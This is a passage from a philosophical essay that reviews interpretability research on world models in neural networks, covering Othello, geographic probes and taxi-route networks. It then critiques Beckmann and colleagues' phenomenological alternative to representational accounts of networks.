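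Without further restrictions, this condition is trivial, because even a network with random weights can satisfy it. Suppose g reads the activation of such a network's seventh unit, and φ₁ is defined as "the activation that the seventh unit would have if someone photographed this room and gave the picture to this network". The equation then holds for every room, but only because φ₁ was defined to fit the network.

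Li and colleagues therefore require φ₁ to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. For a network that does arithmetic, the researcher can specify this class mathematically. For living rooms and reviewers, the class might be the functions that a person can understand and describe, though Li and colleagues admit that this is vague. The other function, g, must also be simple, for the same reason that researchers restrict probes.

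The restriction on φ₁ ties the definition to human concepts. If a network tracked a property of rooms that matters for cleaning but that nobody had thought of, it would not count as having a model of that property until somebody found a way to describe it. However, the world W can be anything on which one can define a function, including pairs of numbers, so a network can meet the definition whether or not scientific realism is true.

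Li and colleagues add three conditions to exclude uninteresting cases:

- Learned: as in the XOR network, no equally simple function of the input X gives M.
- Emergent: no simple function of the output Y gives M. If a network's task is to report the robot's position, nobody should be surprised to find the position in a late layer.
- Causal: M makes a difference to the output. In the strongest case, some function φ₂ satisfies φ₂ ∘ g = f₂, so M determines the output completely. More often M determines only one aspect of the output. If a function p picks out that aspect, the condition is p ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, and the aspect has to vary from one input to another.

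A world model can also be local, meaning the equations hold only for some situations, such as text about one kind of puzzle. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

### The sentiment unit and the trap of word counts

The review network's sentiment unit meets the weaker form of the causal condition, since it affects only the tone of what the network writes. The unit is also emergent, because the next letter of a review carries very little information about the reviewer's opinion.

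Whether the unit counts as learned depends on which functions of the input g is compared with. Here g reads a single unit, so the matching functions of the input would read a single character, and no single character reveals a reviewer's opinion. But a function that counted words such as "great" and "broken" would predict that opinion much better, and it is also fairly simple. Li and colleagues recognise that simple functions on two different spaces are hard to compare. They suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and checking whether a simple g can still recover the model.

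They describe the unit as a model of the writer's state of mind, but the evidence is human judgements of sentiment, which are based only on the text of the reviews. Someone paid to praise a toaster they hated would write a favourable review, and the unit would presumably respond to the praise. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the unit tracks the text's tone, and that it tracks the writer's mood only to the extent that people write what they feel. The result also has no bearing on experience, because a unit can track whether someone is pleased without feeling anything.

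Structure in word co-occurrence data can be mistaken for a model that a network has learned. If we count how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large collection of text, then compress the table of counts with a standard linear method, the result already contains rough directions for gender and for the relation between countries and capitals. "GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation" (2014) reports baselines of this kind that performed nearly as well as its final method. If a network receives counts like these as input, we learn little about what the network has done by finding a linear map of the world in one of its layers.

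With physical data, too, a network that predicts the next measurement may seem to have reconstructed the hidden system when the reconstruction was already in its input. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, a long enough series of measurements of one quantity contains a faithful image of a system with many variables. For a system with n variables, each point in that image is formed from 2n + 1 successive measurements.

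### Othello

The most influential evidence for the mirror meaning comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Anyone who hears only the list of moves must work out these changes to know what the board looks like.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two eight-layer versions of the GPT language model on such lists, one on 20 million games of random legal moves and the other on about 140,000 championship games. Neither network received the rules or a picture of the board. The first network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, they also trained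 a network without any games that opened with one particular move out of the four possible. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the network's best layer. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time, so the probe's own training alone does not explain the low error rate.

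Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. They also tested 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, which the network could not have learned from its training games. For these, the average was 0.06 with the intervention and 2.59 without it.

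*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler code in the network trained on random games. The researchers trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75.0 per cent for probes trained to tell black from white. A black disc belongs to the player about to move on black's turns and to the opponent on white's, so working out its colour means combining ownership with the turn. This is XOR again, which a linear probe can't compute. The researchers could also change a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activations at each layer, which led to an average of 0.10 errors. They warn of "projecting our preconceptions", because the network encoded ownership more simply than the colours that seem natural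 to a person watching the board.

Under the 2025 definition, who owns each disc on this board is learned, but which squares are occupied is not. A linear function of the input can already tell occupied squares from empty ones, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name appears in the list of moves. Ownership is also emergent, since a list of legal moves leaves much of the board undetermined, and the interventions show that ownership is causal.

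However, the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and more of them are legal moves. One such rule might be based on whether a square is empty and certain discs surround it. Changing the board still changed the predictions in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the change. The network therefore seems to use both the board and simpler rules. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues accept that it relies on "a variety of brittle heuristics" as well as a world model.

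One can therefore read the network as a collection of local rules, but it could still represent the board. Many local rules together could keep an accurate record of 64 squares, and other rules could bypass that record. Local rules do weaken the claim that the network has learned how the game works in general. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves structure (a homomorphism). It takes training on Othello as support for the idea that language models internalise "the structured dynamics and rules of a complex system". The probes and interventions from 2022 and 2023 mainly support the weaker claim that the network records the current position. The network does encode which discs the last move flipped, but with eight layers it can't apply up to 60 such changes in sequence.

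The Othello network, then, has an internal record that mirrors the board, although nobody built a predictor of future boards into it. This does not support indirect perception, because the network receives only the names of squares and has no perception of a board that the record could replace.

### Space and time in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the real world inside the Llama-2 language models. They gave the models place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. They also trained probes to predict dates for historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

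| Data | Number of names | R² for the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Art and entertainment (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (date) | 28,389 | 0.746 |

A probe's high scores don't prove that the model has a map. The model might encode only which country a place is in, and the probe could supply the geography by learning to give every place in France the latitude of central France. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they trained the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error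 rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when countries were left out. The probe tended to put the left-out countries in the right direction relative to other places but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the probes extract something the model had learned. When they left out whole boroughs of New York City, the error was 0.433, only slightly better than chance.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" reports single units whose activations follow location or date. Fixing one such unit at different values changed the decade a smaller Llama-2 model gave for a song, a film and a book. This is evidence that the model uses the unit to date works, although the test covered one unit and three works.

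Word statistics make it harder to say what these maps are about. People often mention neighbouring cities together, so counts of which place names occur together contain rough geographical information. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that used such statistics to recover relative positions, including one by Louwerse and Benesh (2012) on *The Lord of the Rings*. If the text of a novel encodes the layout of Middle-earth, a map recovered from text can't by itself show that the places exist. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies of real places covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. That makes crude word counts a less likely explanation for Gurnee and Tegmark's results, but a richer summary of how people write about places might still explain them.

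Li and colleagues say more work would be needed to show that the geography is a learned world model in their sense. But the input in these experiments was a name, not a table of counts, so their definition calls for a comparison with what a simple function could predict from the name itself. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes such a comparison. For places in the world and the United States, the spelling of their names accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R². The probes recover 63 to 77 per cent of what spelling leaves unexplained. For example, if spelling scored 0.6 and the probe scored 0.9, the probe would have recovered three-quarters of the remaining 0.4. For New York City, the scores could reflect either a map of the city or clues in the names.

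For the two larger regions, this is decent evidence that the network mirrors something beyond its input. It is still unclear whether that is the Earth or only the way people write about it. Gurnee and Tegmark say that such representations are not a dynamic, causal world model. The finding also implies nothing about experience, since people can know where Rome is without seeing it or picturing a map.

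### When good predictions go with a bad model

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They define a network as recovering the environment if it gives a real chance to all the sequences the rules allow and no others. They prove that a network meets this standard if all its next-step predictions are right. But a network whose predictions are nearly always right can still be very far from meeting it, so behaviour is harder to interpret than it seems.

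They illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that goes on until the board is full. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a column is a legal choice until it fills up. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of any discs, gives a valid next move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Its mistakes appear only over longer stretches of play.

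Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same street corner, the network should allow the same onward routes from both (compression). If they lead to different corners, it should allow some onward routes from one but not from the other (distinction). The researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Nearly all the turns the networks generated were legal, and the networks usually found the shortest route. Probes also suggested that their activations encoded the taxi's location.

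The longer tests gave a very different result. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the networks' outputs had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets, and performance broke down when they forced the taxi to take detours. This is strong evidence that the networks' behaviour did not match a correct model, but weaker evidence about the mirror, because the tests don't examine the network's internals. The tests also don't measure perception, since one can compare the routes that a system allows without knowing whether or how it senses its surroundings.

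Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, made a related argument about physics. They trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted planets' paths well, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should predict the force correctly in new cases, but this network's predictions were poor. The law that best fit them was nonsensical and changed depending on which part of the data they examined.

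Their general method, the inductive bias probe, retrains a network many times on small invented tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state of the environment. A network with the right model should give the same answer for inputs that lead to the same state and usually different answers for inputs that lead to different states. In Othello, networks tended instead to group boards by which moves were legal. The test has some practical value, because networks that did better on it also did better when retrained for other tasks that depended on the state.

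These results concern a demanding version of matching behaviour, in which the network has to adapt to new tasks as a physicist would. They don't show that the orbit network contained a false theory of force while predicting orbits. As the paper explains, Kepler predicted orbits very accurately before Newton explained them. The network may have predicted orbits without using force, and produced a makeshift version of it only when the researchers required one.

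According to neuro-representationalism, the brain learns symbols for scientific entities such as force. This network learned to predict its data very well without representing force in any way that helped on a new task. Brains may differ from this network, but good prediction alone can't establish that a learner has found what science describes. It also can't establish whether people see a ball or only a model of it, since they could catch it either way without knowing Newton's laws.

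### The taxi network's hidden map

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside one of the disputed taxi networks, which Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks through Manhattan. Pierre Beckmann was also the first author of *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023), which criticized representation talk.

The researchers found a direction in the activations for each intersection by averaging the activations over rides that passed through it and subtracting the overall average. At the best layer, they could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy on new rides. To test whether the network used these directions, they took cases where the taxi was one move from its destination, subtracted the direction for its actual intersection and added the direction for a different one, from which another turn would reach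 the destination. In 200 such cases, the network produced the right turn for the new location 93 per cent of the time. It produced that turn only 8 per cent of the time when they used the directions for random intersections, and never when they left the activations unchanged.

They also found a state that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

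If the network's map is so good, overlap between its representations of intersections may explain its bad routes. The network represents thousands of intersections as directions in a small part of its activation space, so these directions overlap, as features in superposition do. The tests that produced the impossible streets used destinations typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. Late in such a ride, the signal for the taxi's actual location sometimes weakens, and the direction for another intersection can become the strongest. The network may then output a turn that is legal at that intersection but not where the taxi is.

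This is a clear example of misrepresentation, because the network's state for a location is wrong and correcting it helps. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection throughout the ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the share of detours that the taxi completed rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. They also examined 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test. In every pair, the network had correctly encoded that both routes led to the same intersection, and the problems came later in the ride.

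Their findings offer another interpretation of the tendency to group states by legal moves. In the taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. If the network confuses two of them, its next turn will still be legal, and signals from earlier positions can help it recover the correct intersection. The grouping can therefore protect an accurate map from small errors, even though it looks like a shortcut when researchers test only behaviour.

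For this network, the evidence supports the mirror meaning and counts against matching behaviour on long or unusual rides. The map also appears to meet Williams's two conditions for structural correspondence. But this result doesn't extend to the other taxi networks. The researchers could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of the intersections in the network trained on shortest paths, which completed none of the detours. For the network trained on a noisier version of those paths, the figures were 17.1 per cent of intersections and 0.2 per cent of detours. The diagnosis of an incoherent map still looks right for these two networks, even though both had a working compass.

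Training a network to predict its own next internal state, as well as the next turn, gave it a better record of the streets. A linear probe identified the next intersection in 94.8 per cent of cases, compared with 81.9 per cent for a network of the same size trained only on turns. Training a network to predict its own states can therefore improve its record of the world, at least in a simple world where each move has one possible result.

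Beckmann and colleagues prefer studying "world modeling", the several abilities a network uses to represent and navigate its environment, to asking whether the network has a world model. They say that the network represents intersections and streets, but these claims don't depend on any theory of the brain or of conscious experience. The map works by raising the scores of legal turns and lowering those of illegal ones. This doesn't require any part of the network to look at the map, so the experiments give no reason to say that the network perceives a map instead of Manhattan.

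## Describing networks without representations

Pierre Beckmann proposed a way to describe networks without representations of external things more than three years before he helped to find a map inside a taxi network. In *An Alternative to Cognitivism*, the journal version of their preprint *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) first argue against taking representation talk literally, then offer a replacement drawn from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the first-person point of view. A reader could accept the argument but have no use for the replacement, or find phenomenology illuminating and still think that networks contain representations.

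### The argument

Beckmann and colleagues don't number their steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A representation is a symbol that stands one-to-one for an entity outside the system.
2. Nobody can break a trained network's processing down into operations on such symbols.
3. Engineers reuse embeddings successfully, but this shows only that embeddings are representations for the engineer.
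4. There is therefore little technical or empirical reason to say that networks operate on representations.
5. People who say so anyway are relying on a philosophical outlook, cognitivism.

Step 1 describes something that few deep learning researchers have believed in. Hinton's 1986 paper on family trees has "distributed representations" in its title, and in his network Colin, one of the people in the trees, is a pattern across six hidden units, each of which also responds to other people. Someone who uses "representation" in Hinton's way can agree with everything Beckmann and colleagues say about symbols.

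They reply in a footnote added to the journal version. Following Francisco Varela, one of the founders of enactivism, they say that the broad notion of representation is fairly uncontroversial, but they dispute the further claim that thinking consists of operations on a symbolic code in a brain or a machine. This clarifies their target but narrows their conclusion, because an argument against a symbolic code gives no reason to stop saying that a layer represents edges. The abstract still describes the opposing view much more broadly, as the claim that networks "encode representations of external entities".

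Beckmann and colleagues also doubt that a network could carry out symbolic operations at a higher level without symbol-like operations underneath. Ordinary computers show how it could. In ASCII, a standard code for text, the letter A is 1000001 and C is 1000011. Each of the seven bits is on for 64 of the 128 characters, so no single bit stands for a letter. Yet a program that alphabetizes names operates on letters, because the pattern of seven bits is the symbol. Engineers assigned those patterns, while nobody assigned the patterns in a network, but this difference concerns where the meaning comes from, not whether a pattern spread over many parts can be a symbol.

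Step 2 has a similar weakness. In the journal version, Beckmann and colleagues make it precise by saying that networks are not elementwise representational. As Freiesleben and colleagues define the term, every variable, relation and parameter must stand for something. A Turing machine fails that standard too. The machine that controls a lift has a 1 in its memory for "the doors are open", but its table of rules may also contain a line such as "in state 12, on reading a 0, move one cell to the right", which need not correspond to anything about the lift. Since the Turing machine is cognitivism's preferred example of a system that works with symbols, failing the standard is not evidence that a system works without them.

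*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) raises a related worry about networks as scientific models. Single units and weights are so hard to interpret that a network's structure seems unable to support surrogative inference, which is learning about a thing by reasoning about a model of it. This is a good reason not to read a network's weights as a description of, say, a protein. But the worry concerns what scientists can do with the whole network, and it leaves open whether some of the network's states represent things within its own processing.

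### What an embedding leaves out

Beckmann and colleagues expect engineers who reuse embeddings to conclude that networks must rely on representations, and they give three answers:

- An embedding belongs to one image, not to a general property of the data.
- The engineer chooses the embedding for a later task, so it is a representation for the engineer.
- An embedding doesn't stand one-to-one for its image, because infinitely many images can produce the same embedding, and so nobody can recover the image from it.

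The first answer fits badly with the third. If many images share an embedding, it encodes what they have in common, as far as the network distinguishes them. That is a general property, so the embedding doesn't belong to just one image.

An encoding is also useful because it discards the rest of the image. For example, a unit might subtract one pixel's brightness from its neighbour's. Pixels at 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.5, and so do pixels at 0.7 and 0.2. Nobody can recover the pixel values from 0.5, but the activation indicates the contrast between them in both cases. Similarly, nobody can tell from the 1 in the lift's memory which floor the doors are open on. If a representation had to be invertible, Turing-machine symbols wouldn't be representations either.

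The first answer does contain a true observation, which is that activations change with every input. But a direction in a layer's activation space can stay the same while the activations change. Suppose a layer has two units, and later layers respond to the direction (0.6, 0.8). One photograph of a cow gives the activations (3, 4) and another gives (5, 2.5). The embeddings differ, but their dot products with the direction are equal:

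0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5

A fish photograph with activations (0.5, 0.25) scores only 0.5. The weights of the trained network's later layers determine the direction, so it stays the same for every photograph, while each photograph has its own embedding. If anything in this layer represents cows in general, it is the direction.

The remaining claim, that embeddings are representations only for the engineer, is the most interesting of the three, and an experiment can test it. It fits the idle copy of the first input in the XOR network, which was useful only to an observer with a probe. But the network's output depended on the OR and AND units, and changing the Othello network's record of the board changed the moves it predicted, so the claim fails in those cases. Beckmann and colleagues are right that an engineer's successful reuse of an embedding doesn't show that the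 original network used the same information, but it doesn't rule that out either.

They might answer that nothing in the network knows what the state stands for, whereas the person who sets up a Turing machine knows what a 1 means. But a network or a brain can use a state without an inner observer who knows what it stands for.

### Units that respond to a concept

Research on single units already raised an obvious objection to the argument in 2023. Goh and colleagues (2021), for example, had found units in a network trained on images and text that respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Unlike the preprint, the journal version answers this objection directly.

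Beckmann and colleagues reply that such work shows only that some units are tied to a concept, and that those units may also do other things. They accept that a region of a network can play a particular part in turning inputs into outputs. They compare removing units to Merleau-Ponty's use of medical cases to study how damage to part of the brain changed a patient's experience. In their view, interpretability researchers probe a network piecemeal, much as phenomenologists have to find tricks to investigate habits they can't inspect directly, and neither group breaks its subject down into rule-based steps.

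This is a sound reply to someone who expects a complete translation into symbols and rules, and later work on superposition supports it. But it concedes a lot. The journal version even says that when a region has an identifiable role, its activation patterns "can be seen as a re-presentation". The hyphenated term means presenting something again by reactivating past experience, without standing for an external entity. A researcher who counts a state as a representation because later processing uses it has already found what Beckmann and colleagues describe. The two sides would still disagree about whether the state is also about something in the world.

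### Where an idea comes from

Step 5 explains why people believe in representations, but explaining a belief doesn't show that it is false. Kepler looked for order in the planets partly because he thought God had designed them on geometrical principles, but the orbits are very nearly ellipses. Similarly, researchers could have inherited the word "representation" from a mistaken theory of mind and then applied it to networks that do have representations.

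A more charitable version of the argument combines steps 4 and 5. If the technical evidence doesn't support a belief, and a philosophical habit explains why people hold it, we have less reason to trust it. This form of argument is respectable, but it depends entirely on the claim about the evidence. Once interventions provide independent evidence that networks use certain states, the origin of the belief no longer matters much.

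### Computational phenomenology

Beckmann and colleagues call their alternative computational phenomenology. Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, began by bracketing the external world, which means suspending judgement about whether things exist outside experience and what they are really like. A phenomenologist looking at a chair describes how it appears, for instance as a solid thing with a far side that is out of view, rather than asking what causes the experience. Beckmann and colleagues argue that it makes no sense in such a description to separate an external thing from a representation of it.

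They bracket the brain as well. They distinguish three sources of data about cognition: measurements of the nervous system, first-person descriptions, and trained computational models. Computational neuroscience compares models with brains. Computational phenomenology compares models with experience and leaves brains out for the time being. The method has three steps:

1. Start from lived experience.
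2. Pick out one cognitive process.
3. Compare it with the mechanism that a trained model uses for a similar task.

The main example of such a process comes from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who described a blind man walking with a cane. Merleau-Ponty argued that once the man is used to the cane, he perceives things at its tip, and the cane becomes part of what he perceives with. He opposed the theory that the man works out the cane's position from the pressure on his hand, and then the object's shape from the cane's position. In his view, practice relieves the man of this task.

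Merleau-Ponty called the process behind such habits sedimentation. Past experiences settle like particles in a liquid and shape how things look or feel now, but they don't remain available one by one. Beckmann and colleagues compare this with training, in which each example changes the weights a little. All the weights then help process each new input, as a person's whole past contributes to perception. The goal of the adjustment is an "optimal grip", a balance in which things appear clearly enough for confident action.

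The comparison fits many networks but not all of their behaviour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites research suggesting that language models can memorise pieces of their training text word for word. Text memorised this way has not been absorbed into a general habit.

A more serious limitation of the cane example is that it is evidence only about what the man experiences. He may well experience no inference at all, but his nervous system could still compute the cane's position first and the object's shape second. Beckmann and colleagues can't rule this out by bracketing the brain, because that leaves the question open. Yet they say that, from their perspective, they "reject the existence of unconscious symbols" underlying cognition. They are entitled to say only that their description doesn't need such symbols.

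### Faces, tilted rooms and RotNet

Their best worked example concerns the sense of which way is up. Merleau-Ponty discussed an experiment by the psychologist Max Wertheimer in which someone looks at a room through a mirror that tilts it by 45 degrees. At first the room looks wrong and the person can't imagine acting in it. After a few minutes the scene suddenly looks upright. Merleau-Ponty thought that familiar objects, especially faces, anchor this change.

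RotNet, a network by Gidaris and colleagues (2018), classifies photographs as rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Its activation maps are strong over faces, which suggests that it relies on the orientation of objects in the scene. Beckmann and colleagues see a "trick" that the network shares with people. Both can go by the usual appearance of familiar things, so neither has to encode an absolute up and down.

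The parallel holds, but Gidaris and colleagues explain the same behaviour in terms of representations. They called their paper *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, and they reasoned that a network can't tell how a photograph has been turned unless it has learned to recognise what is in it. They then reused what the network had learned for other tasks, such as classifying objects. Beckmann and colleagues also list this paper among the works in which they find the neuro-representationalist notion of representation. The result can't count in favour of Beckmann and colleagues' framework over that notion, because Gidaris and colleagues were thinking in terms of representations from the start.

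Unlike the network, the person adapts to the tilted room within minutes. RotNet can identify a rotation, but its weights stay fixed after training, so it never comes to treat the tilted scene as upright. Beckmann and colleagues say that a network is "constantly trying to adjust" its grip on the data, but it adjusts only during training. In a footnote to the journal version, they limit the analogy to the absence of symbols, because networks lack a body that keeps them adjusting. They also note that people look at the features of a face in a learned order, while a network such as DeepFace, which recognises people from photographs, has no comparable order in time.

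### Does it predict anything different?

Beckmann and colleagues hope the exchange will produce new research in both directions. A phenomenologist could start from RotNet and check whether people, too, rely on faces to judge tilt. An engineer could look for a learning rule that makes more sense from the first-person point of view than back-propagation, or design networks whose processing unfolds in time as perception does. These suggestions are sensible, but a psychologist who believes in representations could run the same experiments and expect the same results.

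The cases they describe don't show which of the two accounts is right either. They say that a network trained only on upright faces will fail on upside-down ones, and that translating them into symbols would have let it undo the rotation at once. But a system with symbols for faces would fail in the same way if its face detector had learned to find only upright faces. Symbols help with rotation only if the system also has a symbol for the angle and a rule for applying it.

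The experiments on the Othello and taxi networks don't count against Beckmann and colleagues' framework, because it makes no prediction about their results. One could try to derive a sharper prediction from non-decomposability. If no one could take apart a network's sedimented skill, changing one small part of its state should make the network generally worse. The experiments contradict that prediction, since such changes produced exactly the answers that would be correct for a different board or street corner. But Beckmann and colleagues don't commit themselves to the prediction, and they don't have to, because they concede that regions can have particular roles.

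Bracketing also makes some mistakes hard to describe. The cow network that responds to an empty meadow fit its training data very well. We have to compare its answer with what is in the field to call it wrong. A phenomenologist can describe a person's mistake without leaving experience, as when someone walks towards a cow and finds a bush. The trained network can't correct itself in this way, so an engineer who wants to know whether it classifies cows correctly has to stop bracketing the actual cows.

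### Skill without stored models

Hubert Dreyfus used phenomenology to argue against artificial intelligence long before deep learning. He thought people learn to drive or play chess by gradually refining how situations look to them, so that the situation itself draws out the right response. He argued that past experience of getting around a city changes how its streets look to a driver, who therefore doesn't consult an inner map. He summed this up as "the best model of the world is the world itself". He welcomed neural networks because they showed how the past could affect present action without the brain storing specific memories.

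Beckmann and colleagues take a lot from Dreyfus but object to his use of the word "brain". He based a claim about neurons on descriptions of experience, and by their standards bracketing should prevent that step.

Another difficulty for his view of networks is that a network can have representations without stored memories. The Othello network doesn't need to keep copies of its training games, but it does keep track of the current board. A person at a real board can look to see where the discs are, and so may not need to remember. The Othello network receives only a list of moves, and the taxi network received only turns. Neither could use the world as its own model, because neither had access to it except through earlier parts of the list.

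So Dreyfus could be right about drivers even if he is wrong about these networks. A robot that moves through streets using a camera would be a fairer test of his idea. It would support him if changing the robot's internal record of its location didn't affect how it moved while the streets stayed in view.

### The enactivist objection to content

Enactivists hold that cognition arises from an organism's activity in its surroundings. In Varela's version, an organism becomes coupled to its environment through movement and sensation, and so brings forth a world that matters to it. Beckmann and colleagues share Varela's suspicion of inner symbols. But he starts by describing the organism and its environment from outside, as a biologist would, while they start from experience, which they think comes before the division between organism and environment.

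The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue more directly against representations in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2012). A tree's rings vary with its age, and a scientist can use them to find its age, but the rings aren't true or false. The same goes for any state that merely varies with something else. A theory of representation that begins with such relations has to explain how a state can be true or false, and Hutto and Myin think no one has done so. They call this the hard problem of content. They conclude that basic forms of perception and skilled action have no content, and that content appears only with language and other shared practices.

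In *Neural representations not needed*, Hutto (2014) disputes Matteo Colombo's claim that neural representations help explain why people follow social norms. Hutto objects to weakening the notion of content until it applies to neurons, because the weakened notion either can't provide the needed explanation or is only a label. He adds that neither scientists' success in controlling neural activity nor their habit of using the word "representation" supports the case for neural representations.

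Controlling a network's output through an internal state doesn't show that the state is about anything. Pressing a piano key reliably produces a note, but the key isn't about the note. If amplifying a direction in a network's activations makes it produce text about a bridge, that shows only that the direction causes such text. The better experiments show more, because the output changes in the way one would expect from the proposed content, and correcting a wrong state can correct a wrong answer. Hutto could still describe those results as a reliable match between inner states and outer conditions, on which the network's success depends, without adding that the states have content.

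Supporters of teleosemantics answer that training gives a network's internal states functions, an argument that Beckmann and Queloz take from Mollo and Millière. Hutto and Myin accept that natural selection gives organisms functions but deny that a function amounts to content. For example, a heart that beats irregularly is failing at its function without asserting anything false.

The disagreement therefore comes down to whether failing at the function of tracking something counts as being wrong about it. The heart is a slightly unfair comparison, since its function is to pump, not to track anything. A compass needle near a magnet is a closer one. It points the wrong way, and most of us would say that it misleads the people who follow it. It is much less clear whether the needle itself is mistaken or only the hiker who trusts it, and no further experiment on the needle would settle the question.

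### Absent and abstract things

The standard objection to theories without representations comes from Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, who in 1994 described two kinds of "representation-hungry" problem. Some concern things that are absent or don't exist, such as planning next month's holiday or asking what would have happened if the train had been late. Others concern things that share a property but don't look alike, such as collecting everything valuable in a house, which might include a watch, a painting and an old stamp. In both cases, the surroundings don't seem to provide enough to guide behaviour directly, so something internal has to stand in for what is missing.

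Enactivists can answer that past experience leaves a person disposed to act in suitable ways, and that a disposition needn't contain a description of the absent thing, so the objection doesn't prove its conclusion. It is still a strong reason to think that some internal state must vary with the absent or abstract thing and help control behaviour, but then the hard problem of content arises again for that state.

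Beckmann and colleagues use Jean-Paul Sartre's account of imagination to explain how we can imagine absent things. Sartre held that imagining is an act directed at the absent thing, not the inspection of a copy stored in the mind. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that this act reuses processes from perception, so that a person who pictures a red object reactivates whatever normally makes them see things as red. In their phrase, we "imagine redly". They compare this with DeepDream, a technique that uses an image classifier, which learned only to recognise things, to help produce pictures of them. DeepDream starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make one of the classifier's outputs more active.

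Beckmann and colleagues also use Sartre's observation that someone can picture the Pantheon without being able to count its columns, as if the image had no definite number of them. Pictures from DeepDream are often indefinite in similar ways. According to Beckmann and colleagues, a Turing machine can't explain this, because it either has a stored copy or has nothing. That is true of stored photographs, but a Turing machine can also store the description "a temple with a row of columns", which leaves the number open. The example therefore counts against the theory that mental images are copies, but they could still be representations.

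Reactivation is compatible with representation. If reactivating part of the visual system lets someone picture an absent friend, the reactivated state is about that friend and can be inaccurate about the colour of her hair. Many people would call that state a representation and say that reactivation explains how it works. Beckmann and colleagues call it a conscious re-presentation but deny that it stands for an external entity.

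For abstract matters, Beckmann and colleagues turn to concepts, which they also treat as habits. A concept such as "red" helps people to recognise red things and to imagine them. Concepts also support inferences, and some people have only that part, as when they know that a platypus is a mammal but not what one looks like. Beckmann and colleagues say language models illustrate this inferential side. In a footnote added to the journal version, they accept that people produce and use symbols but deny that thinking consists of operations on internal symbols. The distinction is useful, since a person can do long division with symbols on paper without having the same symbols in the brain, but it doesn't explain what happens when someone does the division without paper.

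### From the preprint to the journal

The preprint appeared in February 2023 and the journal version that June. The argument is largely the same, but the journal version makes more modest claims for the alternative.

| | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Rejecting Cognitivism* | *An Alternative to Cognitivism* |
| Cognitivist reading of networks | The authors "reject" it | They "propose an alternative to" it |
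| Standing of their own approach | A new method and conceptual framework | The outline of a research programme, and not "the only valid approach" |
| What training achieves | An optimal grip on the data | An "artificial" optimal grip, by analogy |
| Language | Little said about limits | Networks have nothing like the shared human world in which people use language |
| Choice of framework | Engineers may use either | The same |

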